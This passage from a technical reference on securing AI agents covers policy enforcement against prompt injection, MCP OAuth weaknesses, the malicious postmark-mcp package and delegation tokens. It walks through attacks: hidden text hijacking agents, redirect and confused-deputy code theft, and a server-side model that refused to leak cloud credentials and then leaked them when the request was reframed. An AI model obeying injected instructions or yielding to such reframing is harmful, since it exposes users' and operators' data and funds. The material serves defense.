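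CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans that its designers wrote to break such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT can't check facts known only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks remain necessary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's restricted Python is hard to analyze in advance and recommends a simpler language. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless reproduced 22 of the 28 policies in full.

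### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Maria might also tell her agent to read Alice's latest email and do whatever it asks. That request gives a policy writer almost no information about which actions to allow. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such tasks than when the user names the action. People often use agents this way because they want to delegate the details.

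Existing benchmarks may understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defenses on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo does. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 44% of its banking tasks as tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL can handle some of these if the privileged model writes a branch for each possibility. Fides can instead restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list. To schedule a meeting, for example, the planning model needs to know only whether an email asks for one. An attacker can falsify that answer, but a yes can't carry Bob's address or a new instruction. The version of Fides tested on AgentDojo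 did not include this feature, so those results don't show how well it works.

Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still have serious consequences. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release, a false yes could send confidential data outside the company. They would also check whether the source has the authority to decide. In Maria's case, the directory may supply Alice's address, since Maria has already chosen Alice, but the document has no authority to add Bob. Limited answers are therefore useful when a wrong one does little harm, such as putting an unwanted meeting on a calendar, but they shouldn't replace an approval.

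### When the credential loses the policy's limits

The limits in a correct policy may not reach the service that carries out the action. Suppose Maria's policy allows the agent only to send the approved summary to Alice, but the authorization server issues a token with the scope "send mail". The mail service finds the token valid, but the token doesn't specify Alice or the summary, so the service would also accept an email to Bob.

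Zhou and Zhang state a condition that rules this out:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls let the agent cause. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example turning a request to the mail service into "send this file to this person". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires that the policy permit every effect the implementation allows.

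With the "send mail" token, E(M(P)) includes an email to Bob, which lies outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition concerns what the controls allow. E(M(P)) doesn't have to include everything in ⟦P⟧, so an implementation that blocks some permitted emails can still satisfy the condition, though the agent becomes less useful.

The company could put the recipient and the file into the token, if the mail service can check them. It could also enforce the limits before the request reaches the service, as Progent does, but this works only if every request passes through Progent. If the agent can get the token and contact the mail service directly, it can bypass the rule about Alice.

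The translation α has to be accurate as well. If `alice@supplier.example` is a mailing list that includes Bob, a check that compares only the address will pass even though Bob will receive the summary. Zhou and Zhang say that a program can verify the condition if the policy and the tool's effects are expressed in a sufficiently simple logical language, α covers every possible effect, and the agent can't bypass the checks.

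### Tools that do more than they say

All these systems depend on accurate information about the tools. Progent checks a tool's name and arguments but not what the tool does with them. Fides relies on trusted code around each tool to label its results, and a wrong label leads to a wrong decision. If an update made a summarizing tool send its input to an outside company without changing the tool's name or arguments, the old rule would still allow the call.

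Zhou and Zhang propose giving each tool an effect contract that lists what data the tool may access, where it may send that data, and what it may change. The enforcement point would compare this list with the policy before allowing a call. If the contract omits an effect, the check will miss it, so someone has to verify the contract and update it whenever the tool changes.

A tool that isn't malicious can also give an agent more access than it asked for. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a cloud computer with read-only access. The order, price, and payment are all correct, so a check on the purchase would find nothing wrong, but the new computer comes with an administrator's credential.

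They propose a separate component that holds whatever the provider returns, determines what the new resource can do, and releases it only if those powers fit the task. In their tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but they defined these cases themselves. The method also requires the provider to report the resource's powers accurately.

### Exceptions that a person approves

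In most of these systems, a person can allow an action that the policy would block. Progent would rarely ask for this approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of its policy updates were expansions, so an agent that made 50 updates a day at that rate would ask Maria about three times. How carefully she would read the requests matters more than their number.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% rate of successful attacks with a user who approves everything. They found no successful attacks with manual policy review, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. Neither result measures how often ordinary people approve such requests. Willison and CaMeL's designers share NIST's concern about approval fatigue, but Willison cites no measured approval rate.

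Until there is better evidence, an operator should assume that Maria will sometimes approve a harmful request. Zhou and Zhang recommend that each request explain what additional access it would give and whether a less intrusive option exists. The request to Maria should say that the agent is asking to send the lamp summary to Bob as well, that the suggestion came from a document in the folder, and that the agent can finish the task without him.

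Progent also lets a company set permanent rules that no update to a task's policy can override. If the retailer forbids emailing project files to anyone outside a list of partner addresses, and Bob isn't on the list, the agent can't send him the summary even if Maria approves a request too quickly. But new partners have to wait until someone adds them to the list.

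## Connecting unknown clients and servers: the Model Context Protocol

Progent and CaMeL check how an agent uses its tools, but both assume that someone chose the tools and knows what they do. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to programs that other people write and often run. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, its software development kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

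An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a supplier's catalog. An MCP client is the part of an agent's software that connects to the server and requests its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, its arguments, and a description in ordinary language, which the model uses to decide which tool to call. Because every server uses the same format, an agent can use a server its developer has never heard of.

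OAuth was not designed for clients and servers with no prior relationship. The photo-printing service had registered with the photo site's authorization server before anybody ordered prints. But if Maria pastes the address of a new lamp supplier's MCP server into her purchasing agent, the agent's developer won't know the supplier, and the agent won't be registered with the supplier's authorization server, which may belong to a third company. Registering each of a thousand clients in advance with each of ten thousand servers would take ten million registrations.

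*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how MCP adopted OAuth in stages. The first version required no login. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, rules for finding the authorization server and restricting tokens in June, and a new preferred way of identifying clients in November. The revision of July 28, 2026 made six more changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that these make clients and servers state and check more of what they used to assume, without introducing new ideas about authorization. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still leaves authorization optional, and its OAuth rules cover only servers that a client reaches over the web. A server on the user's own machine gets its keys from that machine's settings.

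### Finding the authorization server

Maria's agent starts by sending the supplier's server a request without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of a short document about itself, which names the authorization server that issues its tokens. If the reply contains no address, the agent looks for the document at fixed locations on the server's site. The agent then downloads a second document from the authorization server, with the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

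The second document also contains the authorization server's identifier. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must discard the document if that identifier differs from the one the client used to find the document. This prevents the client from accepting a document about `honest.example` that `attacker.example` published.

The documents can agree with each other even if an attacker wrote them. A hostile MCP server can name an authorization server run by the same attacker, with a login page that imitates a familiar one. It can also include addresses inside the agent operator's private network. If the client runs in a cloud data center and requests those addresses, it may fetch temporary credentials for the agent operator's cloud account, and an error message may then leak them to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*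 therefore recommends that clients refuse private network addresses.

Once the client has found the authorization server, it generates a one-time secret and opens the server's login page in Maria's browser, sending only a hash of the secret. After Maria logs in and approves the access, the client receives a code. It must reveal the secret to trade the code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. This technique is called PKCE, and MCP requires clients to use it.

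PKCE does not stop a mix-up attack. Maria's agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers over a year, and one of them may be hostile. That server tries to get the client to send it a code issued by an honest server. The client would send its secret with the code, giving the attacker both. Since July, the client has had to record which authorization server it is using. If the reply to Maria's approval names its issuer, the client must check that name against its record before sending the code anywhere. But MCP only recommends that authorization servers include their name, so if an honest server leaves it out, the client sends the code without this check.

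### A token for one server, and requests for more

The client must also state which MCP server it wants the token for. It does this with a parameter from RFC 8707, an OAuth extension, which it adds both when it sends Maria to log in and when it collects the token:

```
resource=https://mcp.supplier.example
```

The authorization server should then write that address into the token as its audience, and the MCP server must reject any token meant for another server. If a lamp reviewer's hostile MCP server receives a token from Maria's agent, it can't use that token to order lamps at the supplier. This protection depends on the authorization server acting on the parameter, which the client must send even to authorization servers that ignore it.

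A token with a restricted audience can still be a bearer token, as in the specification's examples. A thief who copied such a token could use it at the supplier, as the Drift thief did at Salesforce.

Maria's agent might begin with permission only to read the catalog. When the model calls the tool that places orders, the server refuses and names the missing scope, perhaps `orders.create`. The client then requests that scope from the authorization server, and if Maria approves, it retries the order with a new token. An attacker who controls the model's output can trigger this request just by calling the tool. As with CIBA, though, only Maria can approve it, unless the agent also controls the browser where she is logged in.

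The new token covers the scopes that the client requested earlier as well as the new one. The July revision recommends this so that an agent doesn't lose access to the catalog when it gains the right to order. But permissions accumulate, so by the end of a long task, a token that the agent uses to look up a price may also let it place and cancel orders. The procedure doesn't prompt the client to give those rights back.

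The client's initial request for access can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. The server should advertise only the scopes that basic use requires, but some developers list them all. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the security company Tigera, counts authorization of individual requests, delegation, and audit among the matters that MCP leaves to whoever runs the server. MCP also doesn't give an agent a way to narrow its token's scope before passing it to another agent.

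### What a client can prove about its operator

Before the supplier's authorization server shows Maria a consent screen, it needs an identifier for her agent, a name to display, and a return address (the web address where it will send the code). The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three ways to provide them.

| Method | How the authorization server learns about the client | What this proves about the operator |
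|---|---|---|
| Manual registration | Somebody registers the client in advance | Whatever the person approving the registration checked |
| Dynamic registration | The client submits its own details and gets an identifier immediately | Nothing |
| Client metadata document | The identifier is a web address, and the authorization server downloads the details from it | Whoever controls that domain listed those return addresses |

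A client should use its manual registration with an authorization server, if it has one, because the two already have a relationship. When a client and server have no prior relationship, MCP at first relied on dynamic registration, which needs no human effort. Anyone can use it to register a client called "Purchasing Agent" with any redirect URI the authorization server will accept.

Zhou and colleagues show how an attacker exploits that. The attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own site, then sends the victim a link to the real authorization server. The victim sees a genuine login page and approves the request, and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret. One server with this flaw gave AI coding tools access to a company's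 records of software errors.

The July revision deprecates dynamic registration and prefers client metadata documents. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, define the format, which is still an IETF draft. The developer of Maria's agent might publish this at `https://agent.example/client.json`:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Purchasing Agent",
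  "redirect_uris": ["https://agent.example/callback"]
}
```

When the agent gives that address as its identifier, the authorization server downloads the document and checks that the `client_id` matches the address exactly. It sends codes only to the return addresses listed in the document. The identifier is public, so an impostor can copy it, but the code would still go to `agent.example`.

This fails for programs on a user's own computer, which usually receive the code at a `localhost` address, one that refers to the same machine. Malicious software on that machine can present the real agent's identifier, listen at a `localhost` address, and collect the code. Maria sees the real agent's name on the consent screen. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the screen to show the host name of the return address and recommends an extra warning when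 it is `localhost`. Neither measure helps Maria much if the real agent also uses `localhost`.

Control of a domain is also poor evidence of good faith. The attacker in the example above could publish a valid document on a domain that resembles the agent's and list a return address there, and the document would pass the authorization server's checks. Unlike with dynamic registration, Maria would see a domain name that she might recognize as wrong, and the supplier could block that domain. But someone else can later acquire a domain, as the $5 purchase in the ForcedLeak case showed, and publish a new document at the old address.

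An authorization server can therefore accept only domains on a list, or check a domain's age and reputation before accepting it. A supplier that wants orders from anybody will be tempted to accept every domain. A supplier that keeps a list is vetting its clients again, now by domain, but no longer has to issue each one an identifier.

### Forwarded tokens and borrowed consent

Many MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service, and the specification warns of two ways this can go wrong. Suppose the lamp supplier's MCP server gets delivery dates from a shipping company. The supplier's developer may be tempted to forward the token from Maria's agent to the shipping company instead of getting a separate one.

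If the shipping company accepts that token, the agent, or a thief with a copy, can contact the shipping company directly and avoid any limits that the supplier's server enforces. The shipping company's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party. Both companies can prevent this by comparing the token's audience with their own address. At the supplier, the check would be:

```
if token.audience != "https://mcp.supplier.example":
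    reject the request
```

The shipping company makes the same comparison with its own address, so it rejects the forwarded token even if the supplier's developer ignored the rule. MCP also forbids forwarding the token. The supplier's server must instead act as a client of the shipping company and get a separate token from that company's authorization server.

That separate token creates an opening for the other failure. The supplier's server is now a proxy, and it uses a single client identifier at the shipping company for all of its users and their agents. The attack then runs as follows:

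1. Maria connects her agent and approves the supplier's access to her shipping account. The shipping company stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the supplier's server, giving a return address on the attacker's site, and sends Maria a link.
3. Maria clicks. Her browser goes to the shipping company, which recognizes the supplier's identifier and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
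4. The shipping company sends a code to the supplier's server, as it should. The supplier's server then issues a code of its own and sends it to the client that started the process, which is the attacker's.
5. The attacker trades that code for a token and uses the supplier's server as Maria.

The shipping company recorded that Maria trusts the supplier. It had no way of knowing which of the supplier's clients was behind the request. The supplier's server is a confused deputy, because it uses access that Maria granted for her own agent on behalf of somebody else's. To stop the attack, it has to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and consult that record before it sends anyone to the shipping company:

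```
if client_id not in approved_clients[user]:
    show consent page with client name, permissions, return address
```

Maria would now see a page asking whether an unfamiliar client may use her shipping account, so the theft would no longer be hidden from her. She could still approve the client by mistake, particularly if the attacker gave it a familiar name.

### What researchers found on public servers

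Surveys from 2026 suggest that many operators use few of these mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 candidate servers in two databases of internet-connected systems, tried to start an MCP session with each, and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

An open server isn't always a mistake, since a weather service, for example, may have nothing to protect. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where any caller could look through more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers, and addresses.

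They also tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, an anonymous client could register any return address, the flaw behind the attack described above. On 81, an attacker could disable or weaken PKCE, and 72 didn't show the user the return address. Of the 81 servers that relied on another company's login (not the same 81), seven would send a code to an address that an attacker had altered in transit.

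These 119 servers are not a fair sample of servers with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that allowed dynamic registration, because their tests needed it, and had to leave out 316 protected by strict company access controls. They also finished before the July revision. The results are strong evidence against dynamic registration as developers deploy it, but much weaker evidence about servers whose operators register clients by hand.

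The highest figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026). Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers, and tested 414, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. This figure makes the situation look worse than it is, because it includes servers with API keys or other tokens and leaves out servers that demanded credentials before the session began. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential of any kind, 106 of 464 (23%) fit that description. Three days later, 41.6% of the 464 servers had disappeared, so any such count is hard to repeat.

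Exposed servers vary widely in what they let anonymous callers do. According to *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, about 70% of the exposed servers it studied listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. Wiz sells protection against such exposure and doesn't give its sample size. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a scan of 12,520 services in April 2026, found roughly 90 with tools named `run_command` or similar. Censys never called the tools, so some may not work, and it suspected that one alarming server was a decoy set up to attract attackers.

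Wiz also found servers where a tool was a language model with access to the machine's command line. One of these models refused a plain request for the server's cloud credentials, then supplied them when Wiz described the same action as validating a role. That server fails this reference's test completely, because only the model determined whether a request was allowed.

### The postmark-mcp package

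The checks described so far protect a server from the wrong client or a token from the wrong server, but none protects a user from a tool that works against her even though she properly authorized it. In September 2025, researchers found the first known case of such a tool outside a laboratory, a package called postmark-mcp.

Postmark is an email-sending service for companies. The package appeared on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software, and let an agent send email through a Postmark account. Its publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own MCP server on GitHub. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident, so a developer searching there for the real one would have found only the copy.

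Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp added a single line that put the publisher's address in the blind-copy field of every email. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to September 17. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, says that fifteen clean versions had earned developers' trust and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the package had no long record of safe use, and its users trusted it mainly for its name.

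The scale is uncertain too. Koi, which sells a product that screens such packages, put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed that about 300 organizations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed from npm. Neither download figure shows how many victims there were, because automated systems may download the same package repeatedly.

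When the model asked to send an invoice to a customer, its request contained no blind copy. The package added one afterwards. Neither Progent's rules nor CaMeL's labels would have caught this, because both apply only up to the tool call. Postmark received an ordinary request with a valid key and delivered both copies.

### Signatures, registries and sandboxes

One proposed defense is for publishers to sign each tool's definition (its name, description, and arguments). The client would then notice if a server replaced an approved, harmless description with instructions aimed at the model. Padilla tested for such changes by requesting a server's list of tools twice, at least 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and comparing the two lists.

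A signed definition would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the publisher changed the code behind the tool and could leave its description unchanged. Signing the code as well would show who published it, which helps most when the user already knows whose signature to expect. But the publisher could have signed the malicious version as easily as the clean ones, and Postmark had no signed package on npm for a suspicious developer to compare it with.

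A registry could supply that knowledge. If npm had let only the owner of Postmark's domain publish under Postmark's name, the copy would have needed another name and would probably have fooled fewer people. But the publisher could still have offered an honest-looking email tool under his own name and added the malicious line later. A registry that examined every new version might catch such a change, since Koi's software flagged this one, although only after the release. The public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from September 26, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

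Installed copies of postmark-mcp kept forwarding email after its publisher deleted the package from npm, because removing a package from a registry doesn't remove it from users' computers. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 were unaffected. Pinning is sensible for software that can send email, although users miss fixes until somebody reviews the next version. It doesn't protect against changes to a server on another company's machines, because the operator can change the code at any time without the client downloading anything.

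The remaining defense is to run the server in a sandbox, which MCP's guidance recommends. Under the same guidance, clients that install local servers with one click must first show the user the complete command. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), the June 2026 package mcp-server-postgres posed as an official server for the Postgres database and sent out details such as the computer's name as soon as somebody installed it. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the user's database would have blocked that message if the installation had also taken place inside it.

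The same sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an email tool for Postmark has to connect to Postmark, and the stolen copies traveled over that permitted connection. Stopping them would have required checking what was sent over it. For example, a separate component could have held the Postmark key, compared each outgoing email with the call the agent had made, and refused any recipient the agent had not named. Bu proposed a similar component to keep a manipulated model away from an agent's keys, whereas here it would guard against the tool. Somebody would have to write such a check for each service and run it between the tool and the service, on a machine that the agent's operator controls.

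Maria's company has no such place to put a check when its agent uses the lamp supplier's remote server. The company can limit the permissions in the agent's token and the data the agent sends. What happens to the data after that depends on the supplier.

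## Passing authority between agents: tests of tokens that can only be narrowed

An agent that hands part of its task to another agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. MCP gives it no way to do so. Under OAuth, the agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token, because it can't alter the one it holds. Suppose Maria's purchasing agent hires a search agent from another company to compare the supplier's lamps, and the search agent hires a third agent to check stock. If the purchasing agent passes its own token along, either of the others could place orders. With attenuation, each agent could narrow the token without asking the server before passing it on, and the next agent could not widen it.

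### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that can only be narrowed. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value, here called a signature. Nobody can compute the signature without the key or recover the key from the signature.

The lamp supplier has a secret key K. The three tokens in Maria's chain would carry these signatures:

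```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "retailer account 7291")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "product = lamps")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = read")
```

The supplier computes s0 and gives it to the purchasing agent along with the account identifier. Together they form a token that allows everything the account allows. To delegate the lamp search, the purchasing agent adds the restriction "product = lamps" and computes s1, using s0 as the key. It gives the search agent the identifier, the restriction, and s1, but keeps s0 to itself. The search agent does the same for the stock checker, which receives the identifier, two restrictions, and s2.

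When the stock checker sends a request, the supplier starts from K, recomputes all three signatures, and compares the last one with the signature in the token. It then checks the request against each restriction. If it can't confirm that a restriction holds, it refuses the request.

The stock checker can't remove "action = read", because it would have to present s1, which it never received and can't compute from s2. It can't remove only "product = lamps" either, because it would have to compute HMAC(s0, "action = read"), and it doesn't have s0. It can add a restriction such as "action = order", but the supplier requires every restriction to hold, and no request is both a read and an order. Adding a restriction therefore either shrinks the set of permitted requests or leaves it unchanged.

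The protection fails if the search agent sends the stock checker its own, wider token. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to something else, such as a network address.

A restriction can require proof from another service. For example, the purchasing agent could require a recent statement from the retailer's login service that Maria is still logged in. The agent creates a new key and puts two copies in the restriction, one encrypted for the login service and one for the supplier. The login service signs its statement with the key, and the supplier checks the signature with its own copy. The supplier doesn't need any relationship with the login service, which is useful in an open setting.

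### Tokens that others can verify

Only the supplier can check its macaroons, because checking requires K, and anyone with K can create any token. Prakash (2026) writes in *AIP* that this makes every verifier "a potential forger". That does no harm while only the supplier accepts the tokens, but it rules out sharing K to let other companies accept them.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shared a signing key and passed tasks to each other over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google. A valid signature proved that some holder of the key had produced it, but not that the authority was unchanged since the start of the chain, so an agent in the middle could write itself a broader permission and sign it.

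Public-key tokens avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature can't create one. The best-known design is Biscuit, which the Eclipse Foundation now maintains. A Biscuit token is a list of signed blocks. Each block contains the public key for checking the next block, and the token carries the private key that matches the last of these. To add a restriction, an agent signs a new block with that private key, then replaces the key with a new one. The next agent never sees the old key, so it can't sign a version without the restriction. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can check all the blocks, even offline.

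Biscuit also has its own language for restrictions, a small logic language based on Datalog that can express roles and hierarchies too. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), by Clever Cloud, the company that created the format, argues that a macaroon's restriction is just a string of bytes, so each service has to invent its own way to write and test conditions.

### A broker that narrows every token

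In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested a system that narrows the token at every step. They assumed that an attacker fully controls an agent's output and considered four attacks: confused deputies, stolen tokens, privilege escalation, and compromised sub-agents. In privilege escalation, hidden text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task. A compromised sub-agent is dangerous because it may hold more authority than its task requires.

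They first built a stand-in for common practice, in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, unsurprisingly, because the stand-in had no defense against them.

They then compared the defaults of four real systems with eight requirements derived from the attacks. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI, and AutoGen, are frameworks for building agents, and the fourth is MCP. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a model. They read the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and for MCP they read only the specification. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. MCP did better:

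| Requirement | MCP by default |
|---|---|
| Trace each grant back to a person | Partly |
| Only narrow authority when delegating | No |
| Tie each token to its holder | Partly |
| Keep token lifetimes short | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly |
| Spread revocations promptly | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | No |
| Decide outside the model | Partly |

Some of these ratings are debatable. In the same paper, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP alongside other standards and give it no credit for replacing keys or spreading revocations, but partial credit for logs. The result for the frameworks is clearer but less damning than it sounds, because none of the three claims to be an authorization system and all of them leave authorization to the developer.

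The broker is a program of about 160 lines that stands between the agents and their tools. In Maria's case it would work as follows:

1. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker.
2. Maria's permission becomes a token for the purchasing agent.
3. When that agent delegates the search, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon, and works only for the search agent.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its restrictions without consulting a model, and logs the chain of grants.
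5. If somebody revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

An agent therefore needs the broker to narrow a token for each delegation, whereas it could narrow a macaroon itself. Because the broker takes part in each delegation, it can tie each new token to its recipient.

The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 more that targeted its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but random guesses have practically no chance against any working HMAC, so this test mainly checks for programming errors. Each authorization took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

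Dantuluri and Sundi also counted the actions a compromised sub-agent could perform in 2,000 random scenarios. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average, compared with 8,100 when all agents shared one bearer token. The larger figure is just the number of combinations of tools and resources in their simulation, since the shared token allowed all of them by design. They acknowledge that a bigger simulation would have widened the gap.

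The 1.5 figure shows that the broker held each sub-agent to its assigned task, but the scenarios specified that task in advance. In practice, the delegating agent's model would often have to decide what the sub-agent needs, and a model that was hijacked or made a mistake could pass on all of its authority. The broker couldn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that authority never grows along the chain.

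Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and they designed the attacks as well as the defense. They haven't released the broker's code, run the broker with a live model, or built it into any of the frameworks. They also assume that nobody compromises the broker, though anyone who got its secret could forge every token in the system. The defense also depends on keeping workload identities secure, because in one of their tests a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's workload identity.

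### Misuse within the granted scope

The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies may be too broad. Dantuluri and Sundi define the attack this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But their security goal is only that a hijacked agent can't exceed the authority delegated to it, and they describe no test in which an agent misuses authority it does have.

Suppose Maria's purchasing agent lets a sub-agent order lamps for up to $1,500. Hidden text in a catalog then leads the sub-agent to buy forty bad lamps from the attacker's listing. The broker would approve the order because the token is genuine, the sub-agent is its rightful holder, and the order is within the limit. "Blocked" therefore seems to cover only misuse that falls outside the grant, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from privilege escalation. Prakash acknowledges that tokens don't address misuse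 within their scope.

More specific restrictions in the grant, such as a named seller and delivery address, would leave less room for misuse, provided that the enforcement point checks them. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker works with tool-resource pairs, and they note that a real system would have to translate tool calls into that form accurately.

Their paper cites *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), which examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorized. Stripe's toolkit can limit an agent to certain actions and use an access key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies.

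Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, demonstrated the gap by feeding LangChain a fixed output containing a call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the call on a simulated shop. ScopeGate, his own enforcement point, refused it because the account wasn't on a list the operator had written. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around its rules. An earlier version had allowed one that gave the amount as "NaN" ("not a number"), which passed a simple comparison with the spending limit.

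The two studies agree about LangGraph, the only framework both examined, so the findings on CrewAI and AutoGen still rest on VotalAI's reading of the code. Mellafe Zuvic also found that cheaper models attempted unauthorized calls in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for leading models. The cheaper group included old models such as GPT-4o mini, so current ones may do better. Still, operators who give sub-agents cheaper models have more reason to check their calls.

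### One limit, several buyers

ScopeGate's spending limit applies to each call separately, so with a $1,500 limit, a hijacked agent can make ten payments of $1,500 as long as each goes to an approved recipient. Tokens that can only be narrowed have the same weakness, because they record what their holder may do but not what other holders have already done. If Maria wants one lamp and her agent lets two sub-agents make one purchase each, together they can buy two lamps, even though neither has more authority than her agent.

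Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give an example where agents' separate spending limits could add up to more than the original budget. A traveler gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight agent and also delegates to agents for hotels, restaurants, and local transport. If each of the four received $1,500, they could spend $6,000 in total. The hotel would accept the token because it would see only its own branch of the chain, where $1,500 is less than $5,000. In their design, the traveler approves the whole plan before anyone pays, which would catch the overrun if the plan shows the true total.

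AIP, Prakash's protocol, has the same limitation by design. It treats a budget as a ceiling for one token and leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets and offers a remedy for agents that run inside a single program. It represents a budget as an object that code can move but not copy. When a parent agent gives part of its budget to a sub-agent, the parent keeps only the remainder. The Rust compiler rejects any code that tries to spend the same budget twice, but it can't enforce this between agents on different companies' machines.

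Those agents need a shared record of what is left, and the way they update it matters. If two agents both read "one purchase left" before either buys, both will go ahead. The record can end at zero, which looks correct, even though they have bought two lamps. A single service must therefore check and reserve in one indivisible step:

```
in one step, with no other request in between:
    if purchases_left >= 1:
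        purchases_left = purchases_left - 1
        reserve one purchase for this order
    else:
        refuse the order
```

The money has to be reserved before the order is placed. If the record isn't updated until the supplier confirms, another agent can spend the same money in the meantime.

If the agents can't always reach that service, the parent can divide the budget in advance so that each agent spends only its own share, even while disconnected. But if Maria's agent divides $1,500 equally among five sub-agents, each gets $300, and none of them can place a $1,200 order. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that this tradeoff is unavoidable, because disconnected agents allowed to spend the same money would sometimes spend it twice.

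### When nobody knows whether an order went through

Reservations can still fail when a reply gets lost. In a version of Zhu and Wang's case that uses lamps, Maria allows two purchases, and her agent assigns one each to sub-agents A and B.

1. B buys a lamp.
2. A reserves its purchase and sends an order, but the supplier's reply never arrives.
3. The purchasing agent's software stops waiting, assumes that A failed, and gives the unused purchase to B.
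4. B buys another lamp.
5. The supplier completes A's original order.

Maria now has three lamps. Waiting longer wouldn't remove the risk, because she can't tell an order that never arrived from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang keep the purchase reserved until the supplier settles whether the order went through. If the supplier sends a receipt, the reservation becomes a charge. The reservation is released only if the supplier confirms that it never accepted the order and will reject it if it arrives later. If the supplier provides neither, the purchase stays unavailable permanently. Maria may therefore get one lamp when she wanted two, but she will never get three.

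An idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time an agent resends an order, lets the supplier recognize a repeat and return the original result. It doesn't prevent two agents from spending the same budget on orders with different keys, so the reservation is still necessary.

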